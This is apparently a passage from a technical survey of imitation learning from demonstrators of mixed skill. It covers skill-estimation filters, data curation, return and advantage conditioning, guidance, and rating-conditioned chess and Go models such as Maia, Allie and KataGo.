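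Suppose two players supply equal amounts of data on a position with five moves, one of them right. The first player chooses the right move 90% of the time and the second 30%, and both spread their errors evenly. Plain cloning learns to play the right move 60% of the time. ILEED can fit the data exactly with a best policy that is always right and expertise of 0.875 for the first player and 0.125 for the second. It can also fit the data exactly with a best policy that is right only 90% of the time and expertise of 1 and 0.14. The ILEED paper proves that data from other states can determine which solution is correct, if the method is given correct descriptions of the states and those descriptions overlap enough.

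In a simulated maze with moving obstacles, one demonstrator was 99% reliable and nine acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for cloning. The test favored ILEED because the researchers generated the errors in exactly the way the method assumes.

The results with human demonstrators are weaker. On robomimic's Square task, ILEED matched the recurrent policy at 78.0% when both trained on all six operators. It did better on every subset, by 3 to 4 points when a subset combined two skill groups and by 7 to 8 points when it contained only one. The gain was largest when the operators had similar skill, which suggests that some of it did not come from telling good operators from bad ones. That part may have come from ILEED's freedom to treat unusual actions as noise.

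ILEED ranked groups of chess players by skill without being told which were stronger. The researchers split Lichess players into five bands by rating and trained ILEED on their endgames with only kings and pawns. Its estimate of their expertise rose with each band, from 0.921 to 0.933, although the top two bands were almost tied.

These tests all used a single expertise value per demonstrator, because letting expertise vary by state hadn't helped. Varying it by state did help when each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at a different task and acted almost at random on the other two. ILEED then scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator.

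Assuming that errors are random causes problems when people have different aims. Suppose the only actions are walking to the trees and digging. Builders supply 75% of the data and always walk to the trees, while miners supply the rest and always dig. ILEED's best fit is a policy that always walks to the trees, with an expertise of zero for the miners. This lowers the average loss from 0.56 to 0.17, so ILEED would model skilled miners as people pressing keys at random.

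### Guessing who was playing

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption that errors are random. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes instead that every demonstrator mixes the same two behaviors, one good and one bad, in different proportions. Knowing which demonstrator took an action therefore gives evidence about how good the action is.

For example, suppose 90% of one player's actions are good, 10% of another's are good, and both players supply equal amounts of data. If a particular action has probability x of being good, the probability that the stronger player took it is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). If a classifier trained to predict which player took an action puts that probability at 70%, then x = 0.75, and nobody has to label the action as good or bad to get this estimate.

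The proportions are unknown at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating them and scoring the actions:

1. Give each demonstrator a random proportion of good actions, between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a network to guess the demonstrator from each state and action, using the formula above to link its guess to the score x.
3. Set each demonstrator's proportion to the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and go back to step 2.
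4. If the proportions end up nearly equal, start again with new random values.
5. Ask an expert whether a few actions are good, and swap the labels if most of the scores turn out to be reversed.

The last step is necessary because the data looks the same if you swap "good" and "bad". The researchers asked about five actions in their main experiments, but asking about only one worked about as well.

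A reinforcement learning agent then practices in the environment, and its reward increases with x. The scoring network continues to train on the agent's play, and the method repeatedly relabels the highest-scoring fraction of the recordings as good.

The researchers tested the method with six artificial demonstrators controlling simulated robots. They built each demonstrator by mixing samples from an early and a final version of the same trained agent, which matches the method's assumption exactly. Between 10% and 90% of a demonstrator's actions were good in one setting, and between 5% and 15% in the other. The table gives total rewards for two of the four robots.

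| Method | Ant, 10–90% | Ant, 5–15% | Walker, 10–90% | Walker, 5–15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1,342 | 1,473 | 308 | 437 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,377 | 440 | 605 |
| GAIL, all data | 1,387 | 1,440 | 949 | 738 |
| GAIL, good data only | 5,660 | 5,542 | 3,703 | 3,533 |
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 5,932 | 3,959 | 2,962 |

Unlike cloning and ILEED, GAIL included practice in the environment, so practice alone doesn't explain the result. LEOS-IL also estimated the demonstrators' proportions almost perfectly in the wide setting. In the narrow setting, where the demonstrators were hard to tell apart, it counted too much of the data as good. On the walking robot, only 43% of the actions it first labeled good were good, and the practice stage raised this to 92%.

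The researchers set the fraction of recordings to relabel as good to the true fraction, which a user wouldn't know. On the ant robot in the narrow setting, raising it from 10% to 20% cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,756, while lowering it to 5% made almost no difference, so a low guess is safer when the true fraction is unknown.

### Selecting by effect on the policy

A skilled person's recording isn't always easy to imitate, so some methods judge recordings by how useful they are to the learner. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions. The developers of the robot model OpenVLA sharply reduced DROID's weight in training because it made the model worse.

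Their method, DemInf, scores a demonstration by how much it contributes to the mutual information between states and actions:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions, which measures their variety, and H(A | S) is the variety that remains once the state is known. If a driver turns left at every red sign and right at every blue one, and sees both equally often, the mutual information between signs and turns is one bit. It is zero for a driver who turns at random, because the signs don't predict the turns, and also for a driver who always turns left, because there is no variety to predict.

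DemInf compresses states and short action sequences into codes, uses each pair's nearest neighbors to estimate how much information the state and actions share, and scores each demonstration by its average. It needs no labels and no practice in the environment. Dropping the lowest-scoring demonstrations improved policies by 5–10% on robomimic. But the score measures predictability, so a consistent beginner can outrank an expert who varies their approach. If a dataset covers several tasks, the score may also favor the easiest ones.

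*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing et al., 2025) judges demonstrations by what happens when a robot imitates them. All the demonstrations succeed, but some use strategies that are unreliable for a robot, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. The paper's method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy on all the demonstrations and has it attempt the task at several points during training. As few as ten attempts at each point can be enough. A small network learns from these attempts to predict success from the robot's joint positions. The method uses this network to score the human demonstrations, keeps those with an above-average predicted chance of success, and trains again on them.

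Success rates were 15 to 35 percentage points higher than with training on all the demonstrations. The method requires the policy to try the strategies separately, since averaging them would not show which one works. Chen and colleagues therefore chose policy types that can represent several strategies.

*CUPID* (2025) curates demonstrations for diffusion policies with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Its experiments cover robomimic and a real robot arm, and test whether a curated dataset also suits a different policy. An ideal imitator with full history has an average success rate equal to the weighted average of the demonstrators' rates, so giving one person more weight helps only if that person succeeds more often than average. A real policy may fail to copy a successful person, and an influence estimate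 can account for this because it is based on the trained network.

### Failed attempts

*Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies recordings a robot makes of itself while working. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on 200 human demonstrations of each simulated task, let it make 500 attempts, and continued training it on different selections of those attempts. The table shows success rates over 250 test runs.

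| Recordings added to the human ones | Can | Transport | Square | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no further training | 88.0% | 84.0% | 78.8% | 46.4% |
| All attempts | 93.6% | 88.0% | 80.8% | 70.0% |
| Successes only | 94.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 78.0% |
| Successes and selected parts of failures | 98.4% | 92.0% | 88.4% | 81.2% |

Filtering out failures helped on every task, and recovering the good parts of failures helped further. But some of the improvement over the starting policy comes from longer training. On Square, continuing to train on the human demonstrations alone gave 84.0%, better than adding all the attempts and only 2.8 points below adding just the successes. With 250 runs, differences that small could easily be chance.

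Ren and colleagues' own method, which keeps every attempt and labels its quality, did as well as or better than all of these selections. A second network estimates how well each of twelve candidate action sequences will turn out, and the method picks the best. With 100 successful attempts and no failures, the method reached 77.6% on Square. Adding 50 failures raised this to 88.0%, because the second network needs examples of both outcomes. Failures are therefore most useful to methods that evaluate actions, since plain cloning can only copy them.

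### What filtering costs

Weak players get into trouble more often, so their recordings contain most of the escapes. Using the proportions from the earlier example of players lost in the dark, a 70,000-hour archive would contain 3,150 hours of lost novices and 7 hours of lost experts. Removing the novices leaves better examples but very few of them. A cloned policy will also get lost more often than the experts did, because it makes its own mistakes.

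Narrow data can also limit later training. In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues rewarded two fine-tuned policies for collecting the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. The house-building policy improved faster at first. After 800,000 games, the policy fine-tuned on early-game web video overtook it by a small margin and began to show signs of smelting iron, so the team used it for the main experiments. This may be because the web players had more varied aims than the house-building contractors. Chen and colleagues suggest that varied demonstrations may benefit pretraining, even though they hinder the final stage of imitation.

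Filters also tend to favor the most common style. ILEED treats a less common goal as noise, and DemInf lowers the score of actions that the state doesn't predict, including those of people who act differently from the majority. Either method could remove skilled left-handed operators from a dataset of mostly right-handed ones.

Every filter depends on someone's definition of skill. If LEOS-IL learned from an archive of builders and miners, its classifier would probably separate building from mining, and the expert's answer to a single question could decide which of them counts as good play. A filter that ranked Minecraft players by how soon they make a diamond pickaxe would give a very low rank to someone who spends forty episodes building a cathedral. A policy trained on the players it kept would seldom build anything.

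## Conditioning on the outcome achieved

A policy learns nothing from the recordings that a filter removes. Return conditioning keeps every recording and labels each step with its return, the total reward the player went on to collect from that step to the end of the episode. The policy learns by ordinary cloning to predict the action from the history and the label. When it plays, the user sets the label to a high number, and the policy does what people did when they went on to collect that much reward.

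Write g for the outcome in the label. With unlimited data, Bayes' rule gives the policy that Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive:

π(a | h, g) = π(a | h) × P(g | h, a) / P(g | h)

The first factor is the plain cloned policy. The second is the share of recordings with action a that went on to reach g. The divisor is the same for every action, so conditioning weights each action's usual probability by how often the requested outcome followed it.

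When the data come from many people, this selects both people and actions:

P(i | h, g) ∝ wᵢ Lᵢ(h) Pᵢ(g | h)

πᵢ(a | h, g) = πᵢ(a | h) × Pᵢ(g | h, a) / Pᵢ(g | h)

Pᵢ(g | h) is demonstrator i's chance of reaching outcome g after history h. Suppose novices supply 90% of the recordings and finish a task 5% of the time, while experts supply 10% and finish it 50% of the time. If the user asks for a finished task, the weight on experts rises from 10% to 0.05 / 0.095, or 53%. Discarding nine-tenths of the novices' recordings had the same effect in the earlier example, but here all of their data stays in training.

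The second formula changes the mix of moves the policy imitates from each person. If a novice blunders on 20% of moves in some position, and a blunder cuts the chance of finishing to a fifth, then blunders make up only 4.8% of the moves there in games the novice went on to finish, and the policy imitates that lower rate. A policy with memory can lose the effect of a partial filter as soon as a blunder appears in its history, but the return label is part of the input at every step and keeps blunders rare throughout.

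### Decision Transformer and its multi-game successor

Two groups introduced the idea in 2019 for agents that collect their own data. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to fixed sets of recordings. Its network reads a sequence of returns, observations and actions. A person chooses the first return, and the software subtracts each reward as the agent earns it, so the return is always the amount still to be earned. Chen, Lu and colleagues reported that on Atari games, simulated robots and the Key-to-Door task, it matched or beat the best offline reinforcement learning methods of the time that didn't model the environment.

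Conditioning on the outcome requires a target score, which is awkward to choose when one policy plays many games with different scoring. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) had the network predict the target. They trained it on 4.1 billion steps from 41 Atari games. The demonstrators were snapshots of a reinforcement learning agent rather than people, and ranged from beginner to expert.

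Lee and colleagues put the return after the observation in the sequence, so the network also learns which returns are plausible from each situation. At every step it draws a return R with probability proportional to

P(R | h) × exp[κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)], with κ = 10

and then chooses an action for that return. If the two bounds are the ends of their return scale, −20 and 100, every extra 12 points multiplies a return's weight by 2.7. In a situation where 90% of recordings went on to earn 10 points and 10% earned 46, the chance of drawing the higher return rises from 10% to 69%. A return that never occurred there keeps a probability of zero.

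The policy averaged 126% of human performance over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for its training data, and it outscored a cloned policy on 31 of the 41. In a test with smaller networks, Lee and colleagues kept only the top 10% of episodes from each game. This filter improved plain cloning but made the conditioned policy worse, and the conditioned policy trained on everything beat the cloned policy trained on the best episodes. They think that weak play still teaches a network about the game and the consequences of poor decisions. (They trained each model only once, so small differences could be chance.)

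The network received only four frames at a time, so it had little chance of inferring from them whether it was imitating a beginner or an expert. The return largely replaced that inference.

### When the good outcome was luck

Atari games are nearly deterministic, so repeating the actions that led to a high score usually leads to it again. This may not work when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a player can take a safe action that pays 5, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Every recording that ended with 10 contains the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 gambles every time and averages 3. If the recorded players chose each option half the time, plain cloning would do better, averaging 4.

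More data doesn't help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. Here the user could ask for 5 instead, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case in which no target works. On the same scale of payoffs, one action pays 10 nine times in ten and the other once in ten, and both otherwise pay 0. The recorded players chose the good action only 10% of the time. Among recordings that ended with 10, half contain the good action (0.1 × 0.9) and half the bad one (0.9 × 0.1). A policy conditioned on 10 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 5, while always picking the good action would average 9. Conditioning on 0, the only other return, is far worse.

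Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a requested outcome is reliably achievable if and only if, once you know the actions taken, the outcome gives no further information about how the environment responded. A return of 10 fails this test because it shows that the gamble paid off.

Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a label that passes the test. It sorts recordings into clusters while training a second network to predict the environment's next state, and it penalizes any clustering that makes this prediction easier. The clusters then reflect how the player behaved but not luck. Each recording's label is the average return of its cluster. In the gambling example, all the gambles would form one cluster labeled 3 and the safe actions another labeled 5.

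Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a return-conditioned policy and with CQL, the offline reinforcement learning method that did badly on robomimic's human recordings. The best possible average is 1 on each task.

| Task | Return label | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, three actions | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, careless opponent | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048 puzzle | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

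The Connect Four figure for the return label is uncertain, since the paper's text gives it as at most 0.2, a win rate of 60%. In that game, the opponent ignored the rightmost column 20% of the time, and one of the recorded players always dropped its tiles there. That strategy wins when the opponent fails to block it, so many of the winning recordings are bad examples. In the 2048 puzzle, the labels ESPER learned matched the average performance of the policies that supplied the data, so in effect they measured how good each kind of demonstrator was.

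### What the guarantee requires

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy comes close to the return requested if three conditions hold:

1. At least a share α of the recordings from every starting point achieved exactly that return.
2. The environment departs from a fixed response to each action with probability at most ε.
3. The requested return falls by the reward received at each step.

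For a game of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H². In a fully deterministic game, ε is zero and the policy delivers what the user asked for. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With 100 steps, a surprise once in 10,000 steps and 1% of recordings reaching the target, the bound is 102, more than the maximum possible return of 100.

The first condition explains why a policy fails when asked for more than anyone achieved. If no recording reached g, then P(g | h) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The network still produces an output, but no data determined it. According to *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), as the requested return rises, the achieved return follows it until about the highest return in the dataset, then drops sharply.

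That ceiling can be far below what the players' combined skills would allow. If a game has twenty separate choices and people choose correctly 10% of the time, a million recordings would contain about six with ten correct choices and almost certainly none with twelve, even though each correct choice appears in about 100,000 recordings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic game in which the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the game's length. Dynamic programming, which computes the value of each situation from the value of the next, avoids this because each good choice needs to appear only once, in any recording.

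Return conditioning also can't, in general, stitch recordings together, meaning join the good part of one to the good part of another. Suppose half the players earn 5 in the first stage of a game and nothing in the second, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone earns 5, though 10 is possible. A policy conditioned on 5 copies either group's opening. If it earns 5 in the first stage, its remaining target falls to zero, and it copies the people who earned nothing in the second. Whichever opening it copies, it finishes with 5. A memoryless clone with no label would mix the two groups and reach 10 a quarter of the time.

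The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformers and covers later variants designed to address it. Dynamic programming did better than return conditioning on most of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' benchmark datasets. The exception was a set of only 25 demonstrations of a task with a pen, given by people who were already good at it.

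### Labels for beating expectation

Current methods often replace the return with a label for whether an action turned out better than expected. The difference is called the advantage. To estimate it, a value function V first learns to predict the remaining return from an observation. The advantage of the action at time t, judged over the next N steps, is

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), with n = N

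In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used such labels with a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The reward is −1 for each step, with a large penalty for a failed attempt, so the value function in effect predicts the number of steps left. If it predicts 300 steps now and 240 after 50 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 240 + 300 = 10, meaning the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule.

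Before it predicts the action, the model receives the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues pretrained it this way on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task they added demonstrations, let the robot practice, had people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and updated the value function and the labels. Human operators sometimes took over to correct the robot, and their corrections always counted as positive. At test time the label is always "positive".

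In the gamble, the expected payoff is 4 if players choose each option half the time. The safe action always beats that, and the gamble does so 30% of the time. A policy conditioned on a positive label therefore plays safe 77% of the time and averages 4.5, compared with 3 when the user asks for a return of 10. The label still partly reflects luck, because it depends on what happened in that recording. If the advantage were averaged over the gamble's possible outcomes, the gamble would always be labeled negative.

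Labels of this kind also reflect how often an action did better than expected, but not by how much. A shortcut past lava that usually saves a little time but occasionally kills the player could therefore get more positive labels than a safe route whose timing varies.

Practice with these labels more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In one test, the earlier policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97%.

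These gains come from new data as well as from the labels. To separate the two effects, Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same T-shirt and shorts folding data with two other methods. These were advantage-weighted regression, which resembles a soft filter because it gives high-advantage actions more weight in the loss, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both completed far fewer successful folds per hour than the policy conditioned on the labels. The comparison covers only one task. The weighted-regression policy also started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, which may explain some of its gap.

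The 2026 method of Ren and colleagues, which keeps a robot's failed attempts and labels their quality, applies the same principle.

### Strengthening the condition at run time

A policy that sometimes trains without the label learns both what people usually do and what they do when things go well. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, exaggerates the difference between the two:

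π_w(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × [π(a | s, good) / π(a | s)]^w

Here s is the current state. A weight w of 0 gives the plain clone, and 1 gives the conditioned policy. Suppose people take an action 20% of the time in general and 40% of the time when things go well. At weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the policy takes it 20%, 40%, 64% and 83% of the time. Lowering the temperature of the conditioned policy would instead make the action rarer, because 40% is still a minority. Guidance favors actions that are more common when things go well, even if most people do something else.

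In the gambling example, a weight of 3 on the "positive" label raises the probability of the safe choice from 77% to 97%. No weight makes a policy conditioned on a return of 10 choose the safe action, because the safe action never led to that return.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that guidance never lowers the expected return if the label's probability rises with the true advantage and the policy samples exactly from the formula. The paper applies guidance to flow policies by combining the directions the network predicts with and without the label at each sampling step. The user can try several guidance weights on one trained network, whereas other methods require retraining for each setting.

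Their tests on goals use a state the player later reached as the label, rather than a reward, and guidance pushes the policy more strongly towards that state. Raising the guidance weight from 1 to 3 increased the success of the same type of policy from 4% to 30% in the largest point-maze and from 13% to 37% on a task of moving a cube with camera images. Results improved on most of the 24 tasks but got slightly worse on a few, and on some every method scored close to zero.

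Frans and colleagues also tried robomimic's data from six operators of mixed skill, using advantage labels:

| Task | Guidance | Weighted regression (diffusion) | Flow Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 97.8% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Can | 77.8% | 64.4% | 41.1% |
| Square | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Transport | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |

Guidance did better in each comparison, but the table doesn't include a policy trained by plain behavior cloning. In the original robomimic study, even cloning without memory did far better on Square (52.7%). The two studies trained and tested their policies differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it's unclear whether guidance beat simple imitation on this data.

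All of these experiments were in simulation. On real robots, Amin and colleagues found that high guidance weights can push actions to the extremes of the data and make the robot move aggressively. They preferred to raise the threshold for a "positive" label and keep the weight at 1 by default. Extreme weights also depend most on rare actions, for which the network's estimates are least reliable. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) extends guidance to policies trained with PPO, which don't have to be diffusion or flow models.

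### Returns in web video

Each study above had a reward from the environment, a person's verdict on each attempt, or a recorded goal state. A web video has none of these, but the screen may show a substitute, such as a score, the player's inventory or a victory message. A classifier could detect these in the frames and label every earlier step with the outcome.

The first difficulty is that uploaders choose what to publish. If players post every safe session but only the gambles that succeeded, the gamble yields 10 every time in the archive. ESPER's clusters and advantage labels would then favor it too, because both estimate an action's average result from recordings that omit the failures. Similarly, when a speedrunner publishes only a record-breaking run, its risky shortcuts look more reliable than they are.

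Conflicting aims cause a different problem. Suppose a quarter of the recorded hours come from miners and the rest from builders, and 40% of the miners end up with diamonds but only 1% of the builders do. If the user asks for diamonds, the weight on miners rises from 25% to 93%. This suits a user who wants diamonds, but most of the change comes from selecting people by aim rather than skill.

As with filtering, a diamond count doesn't measure how well someone builds. A cathedral builder who collects no diamonds gets the same label as a beginner who dies on the first night, so no value of the label picks out the skilled builder. Counting placed blocks instead would give a high score to the cathedral, but also to a long dirt wall.

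An advantage label can avoid this if the expectation depends on the aim. In Amin and colleagues' system, the value function reads the task instruction, so it compares laundry folding with other laundry folding. To do the same for an archive, researchers would first have to infer each player's aim, from captions or from labels written by a vision-language model. A miner mislabeled as a builder would be scored as a very slow builder. A goal taken from the recording's own future is easier to obtain, since every player reaches some state, but it doesn't indicate whether the player got there skillfully.

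Competitive games have a clearer outcome, because nearly everyone wants to win. But many online games match players of similar strength, so novices and experts each win about half their games. The chance of a win from the start, Pᵢ(g | h), is then the same for everyone, and conditioning on a win doesn't change the mixture of people. The policy still favors each player's better moves, but if 90% of the recordings come from novices, it starts out 90% likely to imitate a novice who won. A rating based on many games is a more reliable label of skill than the result of one game.

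## Conditioning on a skill rating in chess, Go and StarCraft

A single win is weak evidence of strength. By the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above the opponent wins about three games in four, while an equally rated player wins one in two. One win therefore multiplies the odds that a player is 200 points stronger, rather than equal, by only about 1.5. A rating is stronger evidence because it combines the results of many games, and chess and Go servers store it with every game. These records are therefore useful for testing whether a skill label makes a policy imitate players of that skill.

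Write r for the rating. The ideal imitator that sees the full history and the rating is

π*(a | h, r) = Σᵢ P(i | h, r) πᵢ(a | h)

P(i | h, r) ∝ wᵢ(r) Lᵢ(h)

Here wᵢ(r) is player i's share of the recordings made at rating r. The formula is the same weighted sum as before, but over all players rated r and no one else. After a partial filter, one blunder in the history can increase the novices' weight again. That can't happen here, because players with other ratings have a weight of zero.

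### Nine networks for nine ratings

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate Maia network for each 100-point band from 1100 to 1900, using 12 million Lichess games per band. They took the design from Leela, an open-source chess program that learned by playing itself, but trained the networks to predict the human's move. Maia doesn't search ahead. Adding even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while showing it the previous twelve half-moves raised accuracy by about 3. (A half-move is one move by one player.)

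The test set had 10,000 games from each rating band. It excluded the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left. Each program's score was how often it chose the move the person had played.

Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human moves, depending on how far ahead it searched. Every version matched stronger players better than weaker ones, so limiting Stockfish's search lowers its strength without making it play like a weak person. Leela reached 46%, but each version's accuracy was nearly the same at all ratings. One version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

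Maia's accuracy instead had a single peak, near the ratings that each network had trained on.

| Trained on | Best at predicting | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| 1100s | 1200s | 50.8% |
| 1300s | 1400s | 51.8% |
| 1500s | 1700s | 52.2% |
| 1700s | 1800s | 52.7% |
| 1900s | 1900s | 52.9% |

Most of the networks are best at predicting the moves of players rated a band or two above those they were trained on. This may be because always choosing the most common move removes some errors, so a network's choices resemble the play of slightly stronger people. Good moves are also easier to predict, which raises any network's accuracy on stronger players.

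Using a network for the wrong rating reduces accuracy surprisingly little. The worst result, from using the 1900 network to predict the moves of 1100-rated players, was 46%, as good as Leela's best. The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions.

### One network that receives both ratings

Networks trained separately for each rating level can give erratic answers. The 1100 network might find the right move, the 1300 network miss it, and the 1500 network find it again, though people don't usually improve that way. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a single network on 169 million games, with both players' ratings as input.

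Maia-2 sorts ratings into eleven categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a list of 128 numbers for each. The first part of the network turns the board into a set of features without using the ratings. The second part uses attention, which weights each feature by comparing a "query" with a description of the feature. The network adds a signal computed from the two players' ratings to the queries, so the same board features can receive different weights for a novice and an expert. When the team replaced this mechanism by attaching the ratings to the board features, accuracy fell by about one point.

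The table shows accuracy on Maia's original test games.

| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 1999 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| 2000 and above | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| Average | 48.8% | 51.4% | 51.3% | 53.3% |

Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2, which takes the rating as input, gains almost 2 points over one old network used for everybody. If we instead pick the best of the three old networks for each group, the average is 52.4% and the gain shrinks to 0.8 points.

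The gain was larger on perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a network gave to the moves people played. Maia-2 scored 4.07 and the best older network 4.67, which correspond to geometric means of 25% and 21%. The 1900 network had the best perplexity of the older networks even for players below 1600, although the 1100 network had matched those players' moves more often in the accuracy test.

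A rating label can improve a policy's predicted probabilities without changing its top choice. Suppose 60% of weak players and 80% of strong ones choose the same move in some position. That move is the best single guess for both groups, so the label makes the probabilities more precise but leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy improves only where the groups' most common moves differ. Suppose 60% of weak players choose move A and the rest choose B, while 70% of strong players choose B and the rest choose A. If the groups are equally large, the policy's top choice matches 55% of moves without the label and 65% with it.

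### Do the predictions change smoothly?

Tang and colleagues call a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move rises steadily with the rating input. For Maia-2, 27% of positions were monotonic, compared with 1% for the nine older, separate networks. In one mate-in-one puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose from 22% at a rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900. Among the older networks, the 1100 version solved the puzzle but the 1700 version didn't.

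In about 22% of positions, Maia-2 predicts a wrong move for players up to some rating and the right move for all stronger players. The older networks do this in about 17% of positions.

Real players may get worse at some kinds of position for a while as they learn new ideas, so a smooth change isn't necessarily a correct one. Still, the large difference in the monotonic share suggests that much of the older networks' variation came from training them separately. Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's chosen move up to 22% of the time, compared with at most 6% for changing the opponent's rating.

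### What a low rating does inside the network

When Maia-2 is conditioned on a low rating, it might lack knowledge that it has at a high rating, or it might have the same knowledge and not use it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at the highest.

Researchers trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activations. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across ratings. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into moves, to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, the network's success on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement at low ratings remained when this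 layer was trained only on activations from the highest rating. The activations for a weak player must therefore contain most of what the network needs to find the better move.

Tang and colleagues had found a slightly different pattern, with probes of Maia-2's activations estimating Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position more accurately when the rating was higher. Jiao and colleagues' concepts are yes-or-no facts about the board, so both results could hold if the rating doesn't change how the network represents those facts but does change how it combines them into an evaluation.

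A network conditioned on a low rating reproduces the choices of weak players without losing what it learned from strong ones. This fits the earlier evidence from Karvonen's chess networks, which could play below their ability after a random opening.

### Allie and Maia-3

Allie, the chess model by Zhang and colleagues that can search longer where people would think longer, treats a game as a sequence of moves. The sequence starts with the two players' ratings. Giving each rating its own code would leave few games per code, and the network wouldn't know that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Allie instead learns one code for a weak player and one for a strong player, and blends them:

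e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

For a rating k of 1500, γ is 0.6, so the input is 60% weak and 40% strong. The network therefore also learns about 1500 from games at 1400 and 1600.

On 884,049 positions from 2022 blitz games, Allie without search matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the Maia network closest to each player's rating. Predicting moves well didn't guarantee the right playing strength. Zhang and colleagues set Allie's rating input to the opponent's rating, let the models play people online, and estimated their strength from the results.

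| Model | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia network | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling at temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with search | 1196 | 2528 |

Allie without search played more than 350 points too weakly when conditioned on a 2500 rating. Always choosing its most probable move raised its strength to only 2260. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that picks a move in one pass seems to learn which moves they tend to make without learning to check them as carefully.

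*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which also blends two learned codes. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input, and its attention adapts to how the pieces move. On Allie's test positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves with 79 million parameters, while Allie matched 55.9% with search and 355 million parameters. Maia-2 matched 52.0%, 0.4 points more than the nearest old Maia network. *Matilda* (2026), a separate project that builds on Maia-3, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves.

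Another approach is to describe the desired play in words. *UniMaia* (2026) steers a chess policy with written prompts. Some prompts ask for particular openings, so its tests of prompted play keep the opening moves that most other benchmarks discard.

### Ranks and historical years in Go

In July 2024, KataGo's developers released the human-imitating network that Hsueh and Ikeda later tested. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, they trained it on games by players of all ranks and from different periods. Users can ask for play at a given rank or for professional play from a given year, back to 1800. In the announcement thread, *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer says that a single network now covers levels that used to need separate networks or bots.

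The year label selects players by period instead of skill. In a video made with a less-trained version, predicted professional openings change abruptly around 2017 and 2018, the early years of the self-taught program AlphaZero. The change involves an early invasion of the corner. A policy trained on the same games without the year would have to mix old and new fashions, unless earlier moves revealed the period.

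The rank setting selects the right strength only roughly, because the network's strength also depends heavily on how the software samples its moves, as Hsueh and Ikeda found.

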